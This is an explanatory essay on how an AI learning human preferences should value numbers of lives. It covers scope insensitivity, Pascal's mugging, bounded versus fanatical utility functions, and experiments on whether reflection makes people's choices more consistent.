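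Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not call them immoral in general. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, and that a donor whose money turns out to achieve nothing may feel their sacrifice was wasted. They doubt that this defence is coherent for people who find meaning in benevolence, since a truly benevolent person would prefer whatever is better for others. The defence is more convincing for someone who openly wants a personal achievement. A learner has no good reason to correct that person's preference, but it should treat it as a preference about their own giving.

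It is also unclear how many flat answers this preference explains. The bird survey asked what households would pay every year to save a certain number of birds every year. If adding to "birds I have saved" had almost no value after the first 2,000, a household that paid $80 in the first year should have been willing to pay very little in the second. The preference could explain a steady $80 a year only if households restarted their count every year, which would be strange if they cared about what they achieved over a lifetime.

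A learner could test for this preference by asking about rescues in which the respondent plays no part. For instance, it could ask how much better it is if a foreign government saves 200,000 birds instead of 2,000. People whose concern levels off only for their own contributions should say that it is far better, because they have contributed the same amount either way. The flood-protection experiment doesn't show whether people have this preference, because its participants imagined being the minister who saved the lives.

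## Bounded or linear at vast scales: timid and fanatical objectives

Suppose an AI could guarantee a future in which 10¹⁰⁰ people live long and happy lives. Its only alternative is a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10¹⁰² such lives and a 90 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct at once. If every life counts the same, the gamble is worth an expected 10¹⁰¹ lives, ten times as much as the guaranteed future. Alex Mennen, who posted this case on LessWrong, thinks almost everyone would refuse the gamble and consider it crazy to accept.

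The argument that value is nearly proportional at ordinary scales applies only when a choice affects a tiny part of the world. It doesn't settle this case, because the choice here decides whether any people will exist.

Refusing the gamble doesn't imply that value has a ceiling. If extinction counts as zero, a person who refuses only has to think that 10¹⁰² lives are less than ten times as good as 10¹⁰⁰. If value grows as Nᵃ, where N is the number of lives, this is true whenever a is below one half, even though value still grows without limit. If a is one half, the person would be indifferent.

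### Preference or failure to grasp the numbers?

Readers of Mennen's post disagreed about what the refusal shows. One, who was inclined to take the gamble, suggested that people react to the exponents as if they were comparing 100 with 102, so the two futures seem almost equally good. Another objected that people often notice their own scope insensitivity and decide it is wrong, so recording their first reaction does not settle the question.

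Mennen accepts that reply for birds, where there is an explicit reason to correct the reaction, but knows of no comparable reason here. He grants that there is no objective way to separate preferences from biases, but thinks it becomes hard to deny that something is a preference when people hold it firmly enough and the arguments against it are weak enough.

Researchers could test the suggestion about exponents by leaving them out and saying that the larger civilisation would have a hundred times as many people. Anyone who still refused would not be misled by how close 100 is to 102, though they might be unable to imagine either future.

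A third reader thought extinction was far worse than zero, because it would end everything humanity might have become. If extinction is worth −X, the gamble is worth 10¹⁰¹ − 0.9X, which is less than 10¹⁰⁰ when X is above 10¹⁰¹. So someone who counts every life equally could refuse the gamble. But large enough populations would outweigh any fixed penalty. If the two populations were 10¹¹⁰ and 10¹¹², for example, a penalty of 10¹⁰² would hardly matter. The reader replied that no finite number of lives would justify a 90 per cent chance of extinction, which means giving up linear aggregation.

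A learner could check this explanation by replacing extinction with a civilisation of 10⁹⁸ people. Someone who refused the original gamble only because it risked extinction should accept the new one. Someone who dislikes risk itself might still refuse, so the learner would also need to ask about choices without risk.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a more extreme thought experiment that tests directly for a ceiling. A stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. Yudkowsky uses 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Someone who counts every life equally should pay unless the stranger is almost unimaginably unlikely to be telling the truth.

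Yudkowsky considered a rule that would make the probability that small. If n people's lives depend on one person's decision, only about one person in n can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should initially give that a probability of about 1/n. Mennen replies that people's beliefs don't work this way. If the stranger tore open the sky, most people would start taking the threat seriously. Someone who started with a probability of one in 3↑↑↑3 could not, because no evidence a human could take in would be strong enough. Yudkowsky estimates that the chance of such evidence being fake can't be lower than about one in 10 to the power 10²⁶, which is vastly larger than one in 3↑↑↑3.

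If people give the threat a higher probability than that and still refuse, their values may be bounded. Suppose someone would never give up saving one person for certain to get a probability p of saving N people, however large N is. Let u(N) be the utility of saving N people, with u(0) = 0. If they maximise expected utility, then p × u(N) is at most u(1), so u(N) cannot exceed u(1)/p. Someone who refuses every such offer at a probability of one in a billion must therefore think that saving any number of people is at most a billion times as good as saving one.

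This inference requires the probability of the threat being real to stay the same as the stakes rise. If larger threats are less believable, a person can refuse all of them even if their utility is unbounded. People may also refuse because a reputation for paying would attract more muggers.

Learning an objective from people's choices under risk also requires them to handle small probabilities correctly, which they often don't. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people ignored a 1 per cent chance of saving lives in the same way, they would always choose to save one person for certain instead. A learner that trusted those choices would conclude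 that no rescue could be worth more than 100 times as much as saving one person. It seems more likely that people would be rounding the probability down to zero.

Refusals alone therefore can't show a preference learner whether the reward function has a ceiling or the planner ignores small chances.

### What the axioms of rational choice require

Decision theorists justify maximising expected utility with theorems. These show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such axiom is transitivity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

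John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given and allows utility to have any shape, including linear, logarithmic and bounded. But its axioms guarantee the expected-utility formula only for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes.

Leonard Savage's theorem derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices, and it covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The utility functions it produces are always bounded because of Savage's seventh axiom, which says roughly that if A is at least as good as every outcome B could lead to, then A is at least as good as B.

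The St Petersburg gamble shows why this axiom rules out unbounded utility. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the prize is worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds one unit to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Now compare this gamble with a sweetened version that pays one extra unit however the coin falls:

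1. The sweetened gamble is better, because it always pays more.
2. Every prize in the sweetened gamble is finite, and the original gamble is better than any finite prize.
3. By the seventh axiom, the original gamble is at least as good as the sweetened one, which contradicts the first step.

With a ceiling on utility, the prizes can't keep doubling, and the contradiction disappears.

Someone who wants unbounded utility could reject the seventh axiom. They could also say that nobody could ever have enough evidence to be sure of facing a St Petersburg gamble, but even a small chance of facing one makes an option's expected utility infinite.

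In a follow-up post, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen argues that linear value doesn't even imply that someone should pay the mugger. For every hypothesis in which the mugger is telling the truth, there is another in which even more people meet lying muggers, and another in which still more people meet honest ones. Adding up the expected effects of paying is like adding 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which never settles on a total. An AI that counted every life equally at all scales would have to limit the possibilities it considered, and its decision could depend on where it set the limit.

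This is a serious problem for linear aggregation without limit. But Savage's theorem shows that a ceiling exists without showing where it is. A ceiling at 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives would satisfy the axioms as well as one at 100 birds, so the theorem gives a learner no reason to copy the flat curve from the bird survey. The LessWrong post *Unbounded linear utility functions?* suggests that people who learned to overcome scope insensitivity would still have a curve that levels off, but at a much larger scale. That is only a guess, but it is consistent with both the theorem and the argument for near-proportional value in ordinary rescues.

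### A chain of small trades

Putting the ceiling very high doesn't remove the difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show this with a story about someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent.

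| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- **Refuse a trade at some point.** This is a timid objective. Past some point, it refuses a slight fall in the probability of a good outcome however much better the outcome becomes.
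- **Accept every trade.** This is a fanatical objective, which gives up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless.
- **Deny transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

The exact numbers don't matter. If an agent always accepts a small enough drop in probability in exchange for a large enough increase in reward, a chain of such trades can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. Transitivity then implies that the last option is better than the first.

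Beckstead and Thomas don't examine the third response in detail. Under that response, an AI that preferred the first ticket to the last could accept all 50,000 trades, pay to return to the first ticket, and start again, and no utility function could describe its preferences.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when it gives bad results. That is reasonable advice for people, who have other ways of deciding, but an AI built to maximise a utility function would need its designers to supply another rule and specify when to switch to it.

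An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has a ceiling and fanatical if it doesn't. Diminishing marginal value isn't enough to prevent fanaticism. If value is the logarithm of the number of lives, an AI would trade a guaranteed 10¹⁰ lives for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ lives. Mixing a bounded curve with an unbounded one doesn't prevent it either, because the mixture has no ceiling.

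Another approach is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. In its simplest form, this rule gives different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years can also be described as many slightly different ways those years could go, each of which may be too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the extreme best and worst parts of the range instead. But the rule still has strange results near the threshold. It treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold as no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life.

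### What a ceiling costs

Suppose a learner gives an AI the utility function u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number of lives saved and K is one billion. This function is bounded above by 1 but nearly linear at ordinary scales, where saving 100,000 people is worth about 99,995 times as much as saving one.

Now suppose the AI can save 10 billion people for certain, which has a utility of 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995. The alternative is a 99.99 per cent chance of saving more people. Since utility cannot exceed 1, the alternative's expected utility is at most 0.9999, so the AI would reject it even if it could save 10¹⁰⁰ people.

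Beckstead and Thomas have another example, in which the AI has no certain good to protect, so the defence that 10 billion lives are too precious to risk does not apply. A raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. An improved ticket has the same chance of winning, but a win has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 999. A further improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. Each change makes the likely result of a win ten times as large and at worst saves one fewer person.

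An AI with the utility function above accepts the first eight improvements and refuses the ninth. The ninth would raise the likely result from 100 billion lives to a trillion but lower the unlikely one from 992 lives to 991. The extra 900 billion lives add less than 10⁻⁴³ to the AI's utility, because its utility is already so close to the ceiling. Losing one life in the unlikely case lowers it by about 10⁻⁹, which outweighs the gain even after both are multiplied by their probabilities.

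Raising K would only move this problem to larger numbers. A higher K may be enough for an AI that runs a hospital, but not for one whose decisions affect the whole future of civilisation.

### A floor on harms

A limit on how bad things can get is harder to defend. Suppose the AI uses the same curve for deaths, so that n deaths have a utility of −(1 − e^(−n/K)). After 10 billion deaths, the utility is within 0.00005 of the floor. Another 100 billion deaths would then lower utility by about as much as the first 45,000 did.

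The AI would also gamble with people's lives to avoid a certain loss. It would prefer a 60 per cent chance of a trillion deaths (utility −0.6) to one billion certain deaths (utility about −0.63), although the expected number of deaths is 600 times as high. An AI whose utility is bounded in both directions is therefore too cautious in pursuing good outcomes and takes enormous risks to avoid bad ones.

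An AI can gamble with losses even if its objective has no floor. If the badness of deaths grows with the square root of their number, as in some models of psychophysical numbing, 1,000 certain deaths are worse than an even chance of 3,000. A learner that copied people's numbness to large disasters could therefore produce an AI that risked larger ones, and a floor would remove any limit on how much larger they could be.

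To Beckstead and Thomas, additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad, and they find a floor on how bad outcomes can be especially implausible. Some people who want a ceiling on goods may agree. In the discussion of *Unbounded linear utility functions?*, one reader who called unbounded utility functions "awful" was still alarmed by a 0.001 per cent chance that 10¹⁰⁰ people would be created just to be tortured.

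But an objective with no floor on harms is fanatical about preventing them. An AI with this objective would let any certain disaster happen to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of a sufficiently larger one.

### Lives that no choice can affect

An AI whose objective has a maximum value must account for how close the world already is to that maximum. If people in the past count towards the total, the AI's decisions can depend on ancient history. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because it seems absurd that someone should have to study ancient Egypt to decide whom to help today.

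Suppose an AI values N people ever having lived at N/(N + 1 billion). It can add one billion happy lives for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of adding three billion. If nobody lived before, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45, so the AI takes the certain option. If 100 billion people lived before, the gamble adds almost 1.8 times as much expected value as the certain option, so the AI takes the gamble. Its choice switches when the number of earlier lives passes 500 million, although it cannot affect any of those lives.

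The exponential curve in the earlier examples avoids this particular reversal, because known past lives shrink every gain by the same factor. But uncertainty about distant lives can still lead to strange choices. Suppose a remote galaxy has an even chance of containing 100 billion people and is otherwise empty. The AI must choose between two plans:

- Plan A adds as many lives as you like here, but works only if the galaxy is inhabited.
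- Plan B has a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding 100 billion lives here, and works only if the galaxy is empty.

If the galaxy is inhabited, the total is already so close to the ceiling that no number of extra lives adds more than e^(−100). Plan A is worth less than 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and plan B about 10⁻¹², so the AI chooses plan B. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory implies some choice of this kind, if distant lives count as much as nearby ones. The example shows that a ceiling doesn't prevent an AI from betting on very unlikely outcomes.

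Mennen thinks it can be reasonable to take distant people into account. If Alice and Bob are both in danger and a copy of Alice is safe on another planet, he sees the copy's safety as a reason to save Bob. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a modest dependence on distant people may be acceptable. But Mennen's example relies on a special relationship between Alice and her copy, whereas the 100 billion strangers in the remote galaxy have no connection with anyone the AI could help.

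An AI could avoid the problem by counting only the lives it saves itself, but it would then have the difference-making preferences that Greaves and colleagues criticise.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers defend fanatical choices except as a consequence of maximising expected value. Wilkinson argues for them on other grounds. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option, even though its chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives is perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰.

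One of Wilkinson's arguments is that multiplying all the outcomes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The bounded utility function with K = 1 billion breaks this rule. It prefers a 90 per cent chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefers saving 10 billion for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving 20 billion. He sees no structural difference between the two choices that could justify the change.

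The argument is persuasive for someone who already thinks every life adds the same value, which Wilkinson assumes in most of his paper. But a preference learner is meant to infer whether people think that. Someone who cares less about the second 10 billion lives than about the first has an obvious reason to treat the choices differently.

Wilkinson's other main argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose a non-fanatical agent thinks a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous good is no better than saving one life. Wilkinson shows that if the agent is uncertain enough about the value of past events, that chance becomes the better option. The proof uses stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected value accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

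Suppose the value of the past could lie almost anywhere in a very wide range. Saving one life raises the total by one, which barely changes the probability of reaching any given level. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain can raise that probability by more at every level. In Wilkinson's example, the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails, and a spread of about a million lives is enough for this to happen.

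Suppose the uncertainty is about how good or bad life was in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation. The agent could find out exactly by spending years on research. Whatever the answer, the agent would then think the long shot no better than saving the life, provided that adding a known amount of value to every outcome doesn't change the ranking. Yet until the research is done, the agent must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and finds it deeply irrational to hold a preference that one knows any possible discovery would overturn.

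### Russell's reply

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in 2023 that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. Two separate St Petersburg gambles show the problem for the principle about learning. A fanatical agent prefers each gamble to any prize that gamble could yield. So if it learned the result of either gamble, it would prefer the other, whatever the result was. By Wilkinson's reasoning, it should therefore prefer each gamble to the other before learning either result, which is impossible.

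One could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which would exclude the St Petersburg gamble but also the Indus Valley example. Wilkinson's proof requires that there be no limit to how bad the past might have been, since otherwise saving a life for certain would guarantee a minimum that the long shot could not. Only so many people can have lived in the Indus Valley, so uncertainty about them can't be unbounded in this way, though uncertainty about the rest of the universe might be.

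Russell accepts that narrower versions of the principles can support fanaticism when combined with strong assumptions. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the Egyptology argument against Russell and another critic, Zachary Goodsell. Both sides' positions have odd consequences, so the dispute gives a learner no good reason to treat fanaticism as a requirement of rationality.

### The pursuit of infinite value

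The possibility of infinite value makes a fanatical objective even harder to accept. Suppose an AI would give up any finite number of happy lives for any chance, however tiny, of some much larger finite number. Infinitely many happy lives would be better still, so the AI must also make that trade for the same chance of infinitely many. With a few further assumptions, it should always choose the option with the highest probability of an infinite good and use finite goods only to break ties.

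In practice, this might change the AI's behaviour less than expected. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping civilisation survive and flourish, which is also good for finite reasons, may be the best way to reach an infinite good, if there is one. But the AI would have strange motives. Its main reason for preventing climate change might be that future people could find a way to create infinite value, rather than that billions of them would live better lives.

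The two aims could also conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build an extremely good but finite utopia, or to keep looking for a way to achieve an infinite good. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more certain that the search was hopeless, but they would stop only if they became completely certain, which might never happen.

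## What people endorse after reflection

One way to tell whether a person's flat valuation of lives is a preference or an error is to let them think about it. If they would still endorse it after learning the facts, seeing its inconsistencies and taking their time, a preference learner should treat it as something they want, and otherwise as an error.

This test doesn't get around the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes. An answer given after a week's thought is also behaviour, and a bias could distort it too. Anyone who uses the test assumes that considered answers show what people want better than quick ones do. Few people would reject that normative assumption, but it helps a learner only if reflection leads people to reasonably definite answers.

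### Where the test comes from

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium for deciding which moral views to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that we begin with judgements made in good conditions for moral thinking, then consider general principles that might fit them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, we revise one or the other until they agree.

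*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a LessWrong post by the blogger Scott Alexander (writing as Yvain), applies the method to a case much like scope insensitivity. Bob, an imaginary man, thinks a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten this answer, he says a hedge fund manager who steals $1 million should get five. When Bob sees both answers, he could insist that poor people deserve longer sentences, but he will more likely decide that he was prejudiced and change his answers. Alexander thinks Bob should keep the tendency he endorses more strongly, and that whatever remains is the closest thing Bob has to a preference.

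Other philosophers appeal to an ideal adviser. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for you is what you would want for your actual self if you had full information and reasoned without mistakes.

In 2004, Yudkowsky applied a version of this idea to AI in a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only on the wishes that people converged on. The AI would treat saving many lives as little better than saving a few only if people still broadly agreed with that after the extrapolation.

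Nobody can carry out these procedures in full, but economists have tried small versions of them with choices about money.

### Reconsidering investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. Each investment led to some amount that the student could spend every year from the age of 65. Many of the 37 choices were the same choice in a different form. One set of amounts, for example, included these two plans:

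- Plan 1 has a 50 per cent chance of paying $150,000 a year. Otherwise it pays $108,000 or $52,000, with equal chances.
- Plan 2 has a 50 per cent chance of paying either $225,000 or $108,000, with equal chances. Otherwise it pays $108,000 or $52,000, again with equal chances.

Students saw such plans once as a tree with two rounds of chance and once as a single list of final amounts. In the list, plan 1 has a 50 per cent chance of $150,000, a 25 per cent chance of $108,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $52,000.

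The researchers then showed students the pairs in which they had chosen differently and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Students could change either choice, both or neither. If they had chosen in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they could rank the options or decline to. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure, mostly with different amounts. The table gives their results as a share of the contradictions they could have made.

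| Type of contradiction | First answers | After both sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different choices in equivalent questions, all types | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two rounds of chance against a single list | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choice depends on a safe option turned down earlier | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Choices in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Only one type of inconsistency did not become rarer. Some students chose differently after turning down a safe investment than they did when it had never been offered. They may have judged later results against what they had given up, though a simple model of this did not fit the data.

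Students might have changed their answers just to please the researchers. To check, Benjamin and colleagues also questioned them about pairs in which their choices already agreed. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46 per cent of the contradictory pairs, so being questioned was not enough to make them change. But only for the contradictory pairs did students read that they chose one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that this word hints at a mistake.

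Reflection made the students more consistent, but the estimate of their average risk aversion did not change systematically as they revised their choices. The researchers assumed that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is yearly spending and γ measures risk aversion. They estimated a typical γ of about 0.67, so doubling someone's yearly spending cuts the value of a further dollar by about 37 per cent.

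Revised choices did lean slightly towards the riskier plans. In an abstract also titled *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin reports less risk aversion after revision in a version of the study with 601 students. According to the fuller analysis, the shift came from fewer random errors. Most of the students preferred the risky plans, and when revising they corrected the safe choices they had sometimes made by accident. Because these students disliked risk so little to begin with, the study can't show whether older people would change more.

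So the students removed many contradictions but still gave money diminishing value. The two are compatible, because a utility function with diminishing value satisfies every axiom the experiment tested. A function that gives every life equal value could satisfy them too. Pointing out that a person's answers about lives conflict therefore gives them a reason to change something, but not a reason to value every life equally.

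### Endorsing a rule and following it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice. For each rule, participants could let it make a later choice for them or choose for themselves. One rule was transitivity, which rules out choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Another was independence, which requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Participants accepted the six rules about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that makes people choose in a circle, only about 10 per cent of the time.

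Accepting a rule did not help students to follow it. They broke rules 30 per cent of the time when they had accepted them and 24 per cent of the time when they had not, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers showed students that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the students changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent.

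Students who resolved a conflict therefore usually sided with the rule. But an online version with 500 people, which focused on independence and its silly opposite, suggests that some people may defer to whatever rule is on the screen. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule just as often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found robust evidence that people were more willing to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. They suggest that people may fail to notice when they break more complicated rules, even after a prompt.

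Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the silly rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let 237 participants revise every choice, including those that broke no rule. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see reasons to break a rule. In one example, both gambles had a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the first had better odds of paying €9, at 42 per cent rather than 38 per cent. A single draw determined both results, and anyone who took the first gamble had a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid that regret might choose the second gamble despite its worse odds.

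Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if someone broke a rule, still broke it after a chance to revise, and did not want the rule to choose for them. They called it a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. The table compares the two studies on three rules that both tested.

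| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck: changed choices to fit the rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck: dropped the rule | Herweg and colleagues: share of clear violations that were intentional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't choose in a circle | 66% | 5% | 73% |
| Take the gamble with the better odds | 29% | 21% | 45% |
| Ignore a result that both gambles share | 55% | 0% | 91% |

The two studies used different gambles, and some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's percentages come from only a few dozen conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of circular choices counted as intentional fell from 73 to 43 per cent.

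Some of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional may also come from people too tired to change anything. But in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, people changed their minds about the rule, so at least some were paying attention.

These experiments suggest that the test's result depends heavily on how researchers run it. A learner using Nielsen and Rehbeck's design would treat most circular choices as errors, while one using the design by Herweg and colleagues would keep most of them as preferences.

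### Which answer should change?

Even when someone admits that two of their answers conflict, they still have to decide which one to change. Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that utility is bounded, faced this problem when he broke his own theory. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised a pair of choices like these:

| | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
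| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Savage preferred A in the first choice and B in the second, a combination that no utility function allows. After thinking it over, he decided that he had made an error and switched to A in the second choice. Switching to B in the first choice would also have made him consistent. Allais never accepted that the original combination was an error.

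The investment experiment shows that making people's choices more consistent does little to settle what they prefer. Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way of presenting the choices that would predict where students ended up. They expected simpler presentations to do better, but found none that did. They also compared each student's choices across the two sessions, and the share that matched rose from 68.1 per cent before revision to 72.2 per cent after. The increase is statistically clear, and the researchers take it as a sign that students were moving towards settled preferences, but it is small given that students had removed almost two-thirds of their inconsistencies between equivalent questions.

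Conflicting answers about birds or lives can be resolved in very different ways. Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, but after paying the first $80 would pay another $80 to save the other 198,000. These answers fail the adding-up test because the two separate payments total $160, not $88. The table shows four ways to make the answers add up, with the power-law exponent each implies.

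| Revision | First 2,000 birds | Other 198,000 | All 200,000 | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the second payment | $80 | $8 | $88 | 0.02 |
| Raise the price of the whole | $80 | $80 | $160 | 0.15 |
| Multiply up from the first 2,000 | $80 | $7,920 | $8,000 | 1 |
| Divide down from the whole | $0.88 | $87.12 | $88 | 1 |

A person who agrees that the original answers conflict could choose any of these. Lowering the second payment to $8 keeps the flat curve and treats the second $80 as the mistake. Moving to an exponent of 1 also requires accepting that each bird matters as much as the last, a moral view that consistency alone doesn't require. A learner would therefore be wrong to treat people's admission of the conflict as support for linear aggregation.

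### Running the test on numbers of lives

Some of the older studies that Benjamin and colleagues review did ask about lives, but they changed the wording and kept the numbers the same. If a disease threatens 600 people, for instance, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same result, yet people tend to take more risks when they read about deaths. In two studies that presented both wordings together, the share who took the risk was between the shares for each wording alone.

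Researchers disagree about what the combined wording measures. The political scientist James Druckman treated it as a measure of preferences uninfluenced by either wording. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Amos Tversky thought that if someone decides differently under each wording, those choices aren't enough evidence to infer what the person really prefers.

The medical grant experiment came closer to testing numbers, because the same students judged treatments separately and then ranked three together, but they weren't going back to correct their earlier answers. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read similarly asked people about two sums of money together. People usually discount a delayed $10 more heavily than a delayed $1,000, and the joint questions did not reduce the difference. They concluded that people either reject the principle that the discount rate should be the same or fail to appreciate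 it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that someone has considered the principle and rejected it.

A full test on numbers of lives would need several steps:

1. People act as officials spending public money, so that their own budgets and the pleasure of giving matter less. They value rescues of different sizes one at a time, with other tasks in between, including a rescue that follows an earlier one.
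2. They see their answers side by side in neutral wording and can change any of them or none. Some people see answers that already add up, to show how often the question alone makes people change.
3. They read arguments for equal value per life, for diminishing value and for a ceiling. The researchers vary the order of the arguments and who presents them.
4. People explain what they changed and why, and say which principle they accept.
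5. They return weeks later and value rescues with new numbers, without seeing their old answers.

The researchers could then estimate an exponent for each person before and after reflection. If most exponents moved close to 1 whatever the order of the arguments, and were still there weeks later, that would be good evidence that people regard their flat valuations as errors. If people became consistent but ended up with widely different exponents, reflection would have removed their contradictions but not their disagreement about how much numbers matter.

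The experiment should also include choices between a sure rescue and a small chance of a much larger one. Someone might value each life equally in rescues of up to 200,000 people and still refuse a gamble that risks all of humanity. A learner that tested only ordinary rescues would have no evidence about how people judge such gambles.

### When people reflect and still disagree

The order in which people hear arguments could greatly affect how they value lives. Someone who first hears Yudkowsky's story about two children on a railway line may decide that every life counts the same, and then feel bound by that when considering a mugger who threatens an astronomical number of people. Someone who hears about the mugger first may decide that there must be a limit. Each could end up with a consistent set of views. Alexander, discussing the mugger, suggested that the demand for consistency might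 be the weakest of the conflicting beliefs.

Evidence from choices about money shows that people can also choose against the argument they find more convincing. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people one argument for independence and one against it, for Allais's choices and for another problem. People found the argument against independence more convincing in both cases, yet most of them followed independence in Allais's choices. In an earlier study, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed rules like independence with business executives for about half an hour, and afterwards most of their choices were consistent with those rules. Later researchers worried that he might have steered them without meaning to. An AI that led such a discussion about lives would run the same risk, and could end up with an objective it had talked people into.

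People may also disagree about what should count as evidence during reflection. The LessWrong post *how to not do decision theory backwards* objects to treating a reaction to a particular case as direct support for a principle. Someone who agreed would give little weight to their own refusal to pay the mugger, while someone who thinks such reactions are the best evidence we have would give it a lot. This disagreement makes it hard to define ideal reflection without already favouring one answer.

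Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't always aim at what an idealised version of themselves would want, and that they have to create themselves partly through their own choices. The investment experiment offers some support for this. When students explained why they had revised a choice, they said in 46 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, but in 38 per cent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. If reflection on lives works the same way, some people will have no existing view about the 200,000th life for a learner to discover.

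Reflection can still be useful. Many circular choices may disappear when a learner asks people to reconsider them, and the learner can also identify which conclusions people share after starting from different views. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on such agreement, but people may not agree about the choices that matter most.

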